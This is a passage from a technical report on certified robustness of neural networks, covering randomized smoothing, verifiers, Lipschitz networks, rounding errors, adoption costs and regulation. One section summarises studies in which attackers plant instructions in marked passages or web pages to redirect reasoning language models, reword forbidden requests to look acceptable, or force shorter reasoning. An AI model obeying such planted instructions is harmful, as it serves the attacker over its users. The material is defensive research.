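Some later work has improved accuracy without reducing the number of runs. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that causes especially damaging errors, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. Certification still took 10,000 runs. On ImageNet, with a smaller version of BEiT, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% without fine-tuning, 68% with fine-tuning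 on ordinary denoised images and 74% with their method. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

Other variants do more computation for each noisy copy. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a local vote around every denoised image, and DensePure denoises in several steps and repeats the process. But extra denoising steps can also lower clean accuracy, as they did in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) by introducing more random variation.

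Lei and colleagues instead trained a single network, rRCM, to do both the denoising and the classification. They timed it against the other methods on one graphics card.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per ImageNet image | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with noise-trained classifier | 100,000 | 80 s | 49.0% | 37.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and smaller transformer | 10,000 | 232 s | 61.0% | 41.4% |
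| *DiffSmooth*, 15 local votes | 10,000 | 335 s | 62.2% | 36.4% |
| DensePure, 5 repetitions | 10,000 | 3,140 s | 64.6% | 38.4% |
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% |
| rRCM, deeper version | 100,000 | 101 s | 64.0% | 51.2% |

Lei and colleagues report an average speed-up of 85 times over diffusion-based methods. Their timings give a speed-up of 39 times over the method of Carlini and colleagues. Most of this speed-up reverses an earlier slowdown, so it is not evidence of a large s. Adding a diffusion model had raised the time per noisy copy from 0.8 milliseconds to 23, and rRCM reduced it to 0.6. Lei and colleagues attribute their small advantage over the oldest method to more efficient software, which ordinary models can also use. The lasting gain since 2019 is mainly in accuracy.

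The speed-up also made it harder to take advantage of better ordinary classifiers. An operator who uses a separate denoiser can swap in a better classifier whenever one appears, whereas a developer of rRCM has to pre-train the network to give an image matching internal representations at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it separately for each σ. Even the deeper version of rRCM certified only 64.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for the off-the-shelf models in 2022.

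### Verifiers and growing networks

Progress in ordinary models can raise k for verifiers. Bounding every hidden neuron with CROWN takes about 1,000 forward passes in a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. If a developer makes each layer ten times wider to improve accuracy, bounding the neurons takes about 10,000 passes, and each pass requires more computation. This raises k tenfold, even though the verifier is no worse than before. The verifier's bounds may also loosen, so it may have to split more cases.

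Verifiers have improved a great deal, but the networks people want to use have grown faster. The largest networks in the VNN-COMP results above had 7.4 million parameters, while Carlini and colleagues' classifier had 305 million. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) names poor scalability and loose bounds as the reasons attacks remain the most common test of robustness. A developer who keeps a network small enough to verify gives up the accuracy that other developers gain from size.

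### Constructive designs and new hardware

Lipschitz networks certify in one pass at any size, but they can only use layers with a known sensitivity limit. Each advance in ordinary architectures therefore needs a new proof, and sometimes a substitute layer, before these networks can use it. Hu and colleagues could not use attention, so they drew on ConvNeXt and MetaFormer, two designs from 2022. MetaFormer had shown that operations without trained weights can mix information between image positions about as well as some convolutions. About four years later, LipNeXt applied this idea using shifts that preserve distances. A delay this long lets ordinary models move ahead again, even if certified designs eventually adopt every useful idea.

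These networks can also miss out on hardware gains. AI chips are fastest at multiplying matrices in low-precision number formats, but many Lipschitz designs depend on matrix inverses or Fourier transforms. LipNeXt needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update of a weight matrix and trains stably at low precision. This is good evidence that the obstacle is not fundamental, though it comes from only one design.

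Precision matters more for a certificate than for an ordinary prediction. Rounding a number to eight significant bits can change it by up to 0.4%. If rounding made each of 32 layers stretch distances by 0.4%, the network's true Lipschitz constant would be about 1.14 instead of 1, and the certified radii would be 14% too large. Actual errors would partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. An operator can keep the certificates sound by running the finished network at higher precision, but the chip will run it more slowly.

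### Passing robustness to the next model

Developers often replace their models, and specialised training slows each replacement. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) measured the training time of three methods that prepare classifiers for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the methods took 5, 21 and 46 times as long as ordinary training.

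The team proposed doing this computation once and reusing the result to train other networks. A new network, the student, receives noisy images and learns to match the outputs of an older robust network, the teacher. This adds only one pass through the teacher to each training step. If the teacher labels noisy copies of an image consistently and the student gives similar answers, the student's majority vote over those copies also has a wide margin. The operator still certifies the student by ordinary smoothing, so an imperfect match can shrink the certified radii but not invalidate them.

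Training three newer architectures from scratch with the fastest of the three methods took 96.2 hours. Training them with an existing ResNet-110 as the teacher took 11.7 hours, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 0.6 to 4.5 points higher. Training with a teacher also worked when each student became the teacher of the next, at least over three generations.

The results on ImageNet were less encouraging. The students were larger networks than their teachers, but their average certified radii were about the same.

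| Training method | ResNet-18 teacher | ResNet-50 student | ResNet-50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

The students gained almost nothing from the better architecture. A developer who relied on transfer here would save training time, but their models would fall further behind ordinary ones with every generation.

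Transfer also did little when the teacher was trained on deterministic bounds, with a method that combines CROWN and interval bounds. Vaishnavi and colleagues smoothed that teacher and measured an average radius of 0.064, and its student reached 0.065. They did not test Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on sensitivity. Such a network could learn from a teacher in the same way, but it would still have to separate the classes by wide margins within that limit.

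### Certification research that helps uncertified models

Ideas from certification can also improve ordinary models, so both kinds of model can benefit. De Palma and colleagues, for example, used certified training to make networks more resistant to attack, without intending to certify them.

Adversarial training is faster with a one-step attack than with several steps, but one-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under stronger attacks suddenly drops to almost zero. De Palma and colleagues noticed that networks trained on several-step attacks have a lower interval loss, so they tried lowering that loss directly while training on one-step attacks.

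The weighted average that MTL-IBP uses works poorly on deep networks, where the interval loss can be enormous. If the attack loss is 1, the interval loss is a million and the interval loss has a weight of 0.1, the average is about 100,000, almost all of it from the interval term. The team instead used a method called Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the losses:

(attack loss)^0.9 × (interval loss)^0.1.

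With the same numbers, this gives about 4, which leaves room for the attack loss to influence training.

Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings, and in some of them it matched or exceeded adversarial training with five-step attacks. With a one-step attack, Exp-IBP takes about 3T per batch by the earlier count, compared with 6T for the five-step method. On shallower networks with longer training, even pure interval training did better than adversarial training with ten-step attacks against large changes to CIFAR-10 images. The team also devised a substitute for the interval loss that takes only one network evaluation.

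These benefits depend on the network and the training schedule, so certified training is not a general replacement for adversarial training. Where it works, it reduces the compute that robust uncertified models need, so their efficiency gap with certified models narrows less than the progress in certified training would suggest.

### More computation for uncertified models

Uncertified robust models also improve with scale. AdvXL, a 2024 project cited in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), adversarially trained a network of about one billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71% under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4/255, more than 10 points better than earlier work. Its clean accuracy is 28 points above that of LipNeXt at the same size, though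 the training data differ.

Zaremba and colleagues studied a different use of computation by varying how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. These two OpenAI language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions.

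More reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate in most of these tests, often to nearly zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against the attacks. Extra reasoning also tends to raise clean accuracy, which most defences lower. Unlike smoothing, it doesn't require the developer to specify in advance which changes an attacker may make.

The benefit was less reliable when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues tested requests for harmful information, where even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Attackers could word a forbidden request so that it looked acceptable, and in some settings more reasoning did not reduce their success. The team also developed an attack that makes the model reason less.

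*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that more reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but only when the attacker has no access to the intermediate reasoning. When the attacker had access, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that even light fine-tuning on attacked data increases the benefit. Developers can therefore combine the two defences to make each more effective.

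None of these experiments rules out a stronger attack, but they do change how much computation counts as normal for an answer. A language model takes one forward pass for each token it writes, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning take as many passes as a typical smoothing certificate. An operator who already runs that many passes per answer has less reason to object to a classifier certificate that needs a similar amount of computation. But smoothing the reasoning model itself with 2,000 votes would take four million passes, which is still 2,000 times the computation of a single unsmoothed answer.

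### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks, an operator can certify an answer without proving anything about the network that produced it. An ordinary model proposes an answer, and a small program checks it. For example, a model might output the claim that u² − 3u + 2.3 is never negative, with the rewritten form (u − 1.5)² + 0.05 as proof. The program expands the brackets with a few multiplications and confirms that the two forms are equal. Since a square cannot be negative, the claim holds for every u.

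*NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) applies this division of labour to open problems in mathematics. Neural networks search for useful functions. A second program rebuilds each candidate in exact form and writes a certificate, and a third verifies the certificate without using the network or the search code. One of the problems concerns gaps between prime numbers. Any suitable function proves a lower bound on a constant called M_k, so the search can use approximations freely as long as the final calculation is exact. For k = 25, this method raised the proved bound from 3.3221426 to 3.3221511.

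An early run with k near 3,600 gave a value above 8, which would have been enough for a new result about groups of three primes. The value looked plausible because it stayed the same on finer numerical grids and was below the theoretical maximum. The exact calculation showed it was wrong, because inconsistent numerical integration had inflated the score. Roeling later certified a value just above 8 for k = 3,655, using a formula from earlier work instead of a neural network.

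Formally checked mathematics works the same way. A language model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows the rules. The guarantee covers the formal statement, so a human still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim.

The efficiency gap largely vanishes in such cases because checking takes far less computation than searching. If a proposal takes an hour and a check takes one second, checking adds about 0.03% to the time. Failed proposals can add more. If only a quarter pass, an operator needs four attempts on average. But someone who accepted the first proposal unchecked would be wrong three times out of four, so the extra attempts improve accuracy as well as providing proof. Almost every advance in ordinary models also helps the certified system, by making the search faster or raising the share of proposals that pass.

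The approach requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a fast way to test it. A solution to a logic puzzle meets both conditions because a program can test each requirement in turn, but showing that a puzzle has no solution may require an extremely long proof. Proving that a neural network is stable is similarly hard because the proof has to exclude every possible counterexample. After a barrier function is proposed for a controller, a verifier still has to check it over a whole region of states.

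Many everyday tasks do not meet the first condition. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a program that checks an image classifier's answer would itself have to recognise pedestrians. Checking whether advice is harmful poses the same problem, and human judges disagree about the answer.

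## When a certificate is worth its cost to an adopter

For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, no program can check whether the answer is correct, so an operator can usually get at most a proof that the answer is stable. Researchers disagree about how much that proof is worth. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a system secure and may harm security by encouraging misplaced trust. Mangal and colleagues accept that few practitioners use certified defences but argue that these defences have practical value, because a proof ends the cycle in which each defence lasts only until someone invents a stronger attack.

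### What a passed check proves

The two papers draw different conclusions from a certificate about whether an input is adversarial, and both are right because they assume different attackers. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes the check during use is not an adversarial example, but their theorem applies only if the attacker cannot change an input by more than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They grant that the prediction stays the same if the attacker keeps within the radius, but point out that real attackers need not respect any such limit.

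Suppose the operator of the earlier linear classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, accepts an answer only if its certified radius is at least 0.5. The input (2, 1) has a score of 5 and a radius of 1. If an attacker moves it by 1.2 in the worst direction, the score falls to −1. This flips the class but leaves a radius of only 0.2, so the operator rejects the answer. If the attacker moves it by 1.6, the score is −3 and the radius is 0.6, so the operator accepts the wrong answer. The check raises the distance an attacker must move the input from 1 to 1.5.

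Whether this helps depends on how visible the larger change would be. An attack at a distance of 0.14, the usual radius for Lipschitz networks, changes each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.6 of a brightness step if the change is spread evenly. The same attack changes each value of an ImageNet photograph by 0.09 of a step, so even an attack ten times as large would be invisible. The objection is strong at these radii, but it would weaken if developers could certify changes large enough for a person to notice.

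A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every possible input. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would give every input a certified radius of 0.34, but with ten equally common classes the classifier would be right only 10% of the time.

Trained networks are less extreme. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are stable. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives enough figures to test this on several networks trained for Lipschitz certificates.

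| Test set | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on certified inputs | Accuracy on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 99.6% | 70.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 89.1% | 95.1% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 71.9% | 75.6% | 53.9% |

On ordinary inputs, then, a certificate is evidence that the answer is right. But these certificates mostly reflect how far the winning score leads the others, so an operator could get much the same information from the lead alone, without a proof. The link between certificates and correct answers also may not hold for inputs that an attacker has chosen to break it.

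Cullen and colleagues conclude that an operator can reliably act only on a missing certificate, but even this is hard to do at scale. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing failed to certify about 30% of images. At that rate, a camera that produces 30 images a second would send nine to a human reviewer every second. Reviewing failures makes more sense for a hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day, provided that attackers cannot flood it with inputs that fail.

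### Changes that the certificate does not cover

An attacker can also make changes that are small by a measure other than Euclidean distance. Cullen and colleagues calculate that, with d input values, a certified Euclidean radius of r guarantees stability only up to a maximum distance (the largest change to any one value) of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.141 shrinks to 0.0025, or about 0.65 of a brightness step per value. An attacker who changes every value by one whole step is already outside that radius, and the standard benchmark for maximum distance allows eight steps.

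Many physical attacks change an image by much more than certificates cover. Mangal and colleagues list eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool facial recognition, and patches that make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit. A sticker that covered 1% of an ImageNet photograph and changed the values there by half their range would move the image a Euclidean distance of about 19, while the certificates in this field rarely go beyond 3. Rotating or shifting the camera can also produce a large distance, even though nothing in the scene has changed.

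In reply, Mangal and colleagues describe stability under small changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. A network that fails on a change nobody can see probably can't be trusted on larger ones. They add that methods built for small changes extend to some others. For example, a verifier can bound the effect of rotating an image by any angle up to five degrees, instead of the effect of every pixel change. They doubt that anyone can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

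The reply justifies research on small changes better than it justifies adopting a certificate. An operator worried about attacks that use stickers gains little from a proof that the model resists invisible noise, even if researchers are right to start with such noise. The radius is also hard to interpret. As Cullen and colleagues note, a radius of 2 might take in all the other images in one dataset and none in another.

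They also warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who can see that an input has a radius of 0.5 can skip the search within that distance and start further out. The proof remains valid, so there are still no wrong answers inside the radius, but attacks outside it become easier to find. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Whether guarantees make users careless

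The charge of "security theater" is more about how people respond to certificates than about the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues fear that an operator who hears the word "guarantee" will skip other protections, such as monitoring and access control. They compare certification to differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about individuals, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect overconfidence to cancel the benefit in practice.

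That expectation may be right, but the paper supports it by analogy, without evidence about people who use certificates. The remedy it suggests is also fairly modest, since a vendor can state the radius, the distance measure and the share of inputs certified. The argument doesn't count against an operator who understands those limits and keeps the other protections in place.

Cullen and colleagues also complain that certification papers rarely give adopters the information they need to choose a method. They ask researchers to report hardware, running time and how much of the work can run in parallel.

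### How long an answer takes

A hypothetical example shows why all three matter. A camera on a vehicle takes 30 images a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds to process each. One forward pass takes 5 milliseconds on one device. A Lipschitz network needs one pass, ProxC needs 51, and ordinary smoothing needs 2,000.

| Passes per image | Time in sequence on one device | Devices needed to process every image | Devices needed to answer within 33 ms |
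|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 51 | 255 ms | 8 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 10 s | 300 | 334 |

The third column assumes that each device runs all the passes for an image in sequence. Eight devices can keep up with the camera, but each answer still arrives 255 milliseconds after the image. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time. If the certificate needs 2,000 passes, the vehicle travels 200 metres before the answer arrives. The last column assumes that the devices divide the passes for each image among themselves, and each device can complete six passes in the time allowed. With 2,000 devices running one pass each, the certified answer would arrive after 5 milliseconds, as fast as an ordinary prediction.

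One graphics card can often process many noisy copies together. If a batch of about 50 took 20 milliseconds, ProxC would run on a single card, while smoothing would take 0.8 seconds per image and need 24 cards to keep up. A vehicle might carry one card but not 24. A moderate reduction in passes can therefore matter more than the ratio of 2,000 to 51 suggests, because it can determine whether the available hardware can run the method fast enough.

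The operator could also certify one image per second, which would take ten devices without batching. That leaves 29 of every 30 images uncertified, so it works better for recognizing a sign that stays in view for several seconds than for detecting a pedestrian who steps into the road. These constraints don't apply to work without a deadline. For example, a laboratory that sorts tissue samples overnight can wait ten seconds for each certificate.

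### Comparing the cost with the harm averted

When delay isn't a problem, an adopter can compare costs. A certificate pays for itself if

q × H > C + a × E.

On the left, q is the share of decisions in which the certificate prevents a harm, and H is the cost of that harm. On the right, C is the cost of the added computation per decision, a is the accuracy lost, and E is the cost of an ordinary error.

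All amounts in this example are invented. If certification lowers accuracy by ten percentage points and each ordinary error costs $1, the lost accuracy costs $0.10 per decision. If a successful attack causes $100,000 of harm, the certificate has to prevent more than one such attack per million decisions to be worth that cost. If a graphics card costs $2 an hour and a pass takes 5 milliseconds, the computation for 2,000 passes costs about $0.0056.

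| Added passes | Accuracy lost | Cost per decision | Decisions per attack prevented, at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 10 points | $0.10 | 1 million |
| 2,000 | 10 points | $0.1056 | 950,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | $0.0106 | 9.4 million |
| 2,000 | none | $0.0056 | 18 million |

In the second row, lost accuracy accounts for 95% of the cost. At these prices, the 2,000 passes cost as much as losing 0.56 points of accuracy, so a method that eliminates all the passes but loses one more point raises the total cost. Computation becomes the larger cost when ordinary errors are nearly harmless. If a mislabelled holiday photograph costs its owner a cent, ten points of accuracy are worth $0.001 per picture, and the computation costs more than five times as much.

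Certification is harder to justify when ordinary errors are expensive. At $500 per ordinary error, losing ten points of accuracy costs $50 per decision, so the certificate has to prevent a $100,000 harm once every 2,000 decisions to break even. If an ordinary error does as much damage as an attack, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, H and E cancel. Leaving computation aside, certification is then worthwhile only if it prevents attacks in more than 10% of all decisions, and few systems face that many. Certificates that reduce accuracy therefore make most sense where an attacker can cause far more harm than a random mistake, as when someone disguises malware to get it past a filter.

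Adopters can easily overestimate q, which includes only attacks that fall within the certified radius and that a simpler defence would have missed. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues at 8/255, adversarially trained networks withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 about as often as certifiably trained ones and were 24 points more accurate on clean images. Compared with adversarial training, the certificate's advantage is protection from attacks stronger than those the team tried.

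The formula also leaves out the cost of withheld answers. If 30% of inputs fail the check and a person reviews each one for $0.50, the reviews cost $0.15 per decision, which is more than the cost of the lost accuracy in the first row.

An operator can make certification more worthwhile by using the certified network only for the most sensitive decisions. If 1% of decisions carry all the risk of a $100,000 harm, and the operator can identify them, the cost of lost accuracy averaged over all decisions drops from $0.10 to $0.001. The certificate then breaks even if it prevents one attack in 100 million decisions. The attacker must not be able to alter anything used to select the sensitive decisions.

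### A certifier with verified code

All of this assumes that the certificates are valid, which depends partly on the software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes two bugs in an earlier certifier for Lipschitz networks. One let an attacker choose starting weights that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The team repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely changes what the network computes but produced the false certificates for handwritten digits mentioned earlier. The other made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, so an attacker who found an input that gave every class a score of zero could get a certificate for any radius.

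The team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that checks programs against mathematical specifications. The program first bounds how much each layer can stretch a vector. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. The new program uses Gram iteration, which approaches from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never less than the true stretch factor, and tightens this bound by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the first three bounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001.

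Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds, however large the network is. In the camera example, a 5-millisecond pass and an 8-millisecond check would fit easily into 33 milliseconds. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It takes this long because the program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. Over a million decisions, the 19 hours would average about 0.07 seconds per decision.

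The verified program certified 95.74% of the digits, against 95.76% for the unverified one, so proving the code correct barely reduced the number of certified inputs. The limits on the networks it accepts are more serious. It handles only dense ReLU layers without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was only 57.7% accurate, roughly 30 points below the most advanced Lipschitz networks. The proof also treats the network's own arithmetic as exact.

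### What rounding does to a proof

Computers round the results of most calculations. A common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, and near one million it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Adding 0.34 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.3125. A network that runs in this format computes a slightly different function from the one the proof describes. That function has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

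Murray tested whether rounding errors invalidate certificates from the verified program. He found 30 false certificates for each of three ordinary trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii that people use, a search around ordinary test images found none. Rounding errors in these networks were too small to matter, though the program could not check this.

Murray then assumed that an attacker supplies the network, as could happen when a company downloads a model. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect afterwards. These steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic and hardly change the certificates, but they leave large errors in 32-bit arithmetic, as in the sum above. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of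 those, he found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

His remedy is to compute a limit D on how far rounding can shift the winning class's lead over a rival anywhere within the radius. If L limits how fast that lead can change and ε is the radius, the lead must exceed Lε + D instead of Lε. The stricter test rejects every false certificate he had found, but it also rejects some valid ones. In tests before deployment, running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic shows the actual size of the rounding errors and recovers some of the valid certificates.

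| Test set | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements from a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network, since a network with the same architecture lost about one point on handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, and the required lead grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 has large inputs and a small radius, so its rounding errors are large relative to the required lead.

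The added computation is small. Murray reports 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. He also cut the time to compute the one-off bounds for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to about 20 seconds by using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding errors. ERAN, another public tool that accounts for rounding errors, took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics card, even in a version that undercounts some of those errors.

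The number format matters more to an adopter. At 64 bits, accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates. At 16 bits, the method certified nothing, so an operator who wants these certificates can't use the fastest low-precision formats. The guarantee is also incomplete. A proof assistant checked Murray's theory, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python. The Dafny program's code is verified, but it ignores rounding in the network.

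### What standards and laws require

An adopter would need a certificate if a regulator required one, regardless of the decision rule's result. None of the main European and international documents on the subject appears to require one.

The closest is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), from two international standards bodies. It explains how to apply formal methods, meaning mathematical proof techniques, at each stage of a network's life. Like researchers, it distinguishes testing from proof. Statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps working under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. The standard describes formal methods as complementary to other methods and notes that they can be difficult to use on large networks. Such standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

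Aviation has the strongest tradition of proving software correct. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. A formal proof could count towards verification, but the list does not include one, and EASA leaves the choice of tools to developers.

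EASA is still writing binding aviation rules, based on the guidance, to address the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

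Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but doesn't require a mathematical proof. Because it requires both accuracy and robustness, a developer who gave up 20 points of accuracy for a certificate might have trouble defending the choice. The article does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

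### Demonstrations and deployments

Researchers in the field describe little use of certificates outside research. Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that companies were willing to deploy models with known weaknesses to adversarial examples, while certified defences had not spread. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification research was still at low levels of technology readiness. These are specialists' judgements rather than survey results, and some companies may use certificates without disclosing it.

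Published successes need careful reading for this reason. The endoscopy, street-scene and quadrotor results came from datasets and simulated systems, as did the results on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is a tutorial from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, on checking these networks with a commercial product. It shows that engineers can now buy such tools, but it does not report on an aircraft in service.

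The tutorial's results illustrate what an adopter can gain from attempting a proof before deployment. One requirement is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict", meaning that no manoeuvre is needed, when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The software proved this for 42 of the 45 networks and found violations in the other three. Another requirement is that "clear of conflict" must never be the least likely advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Only four networks met it, 39 violated it and two remained unsettled. When the software finds a violation, it can return a specific flight situation in which the network breaks the rule, so an engineer knows what to fix. Finding these situations on the ground adds no computation in flight and does not reduce the network's accuracy.
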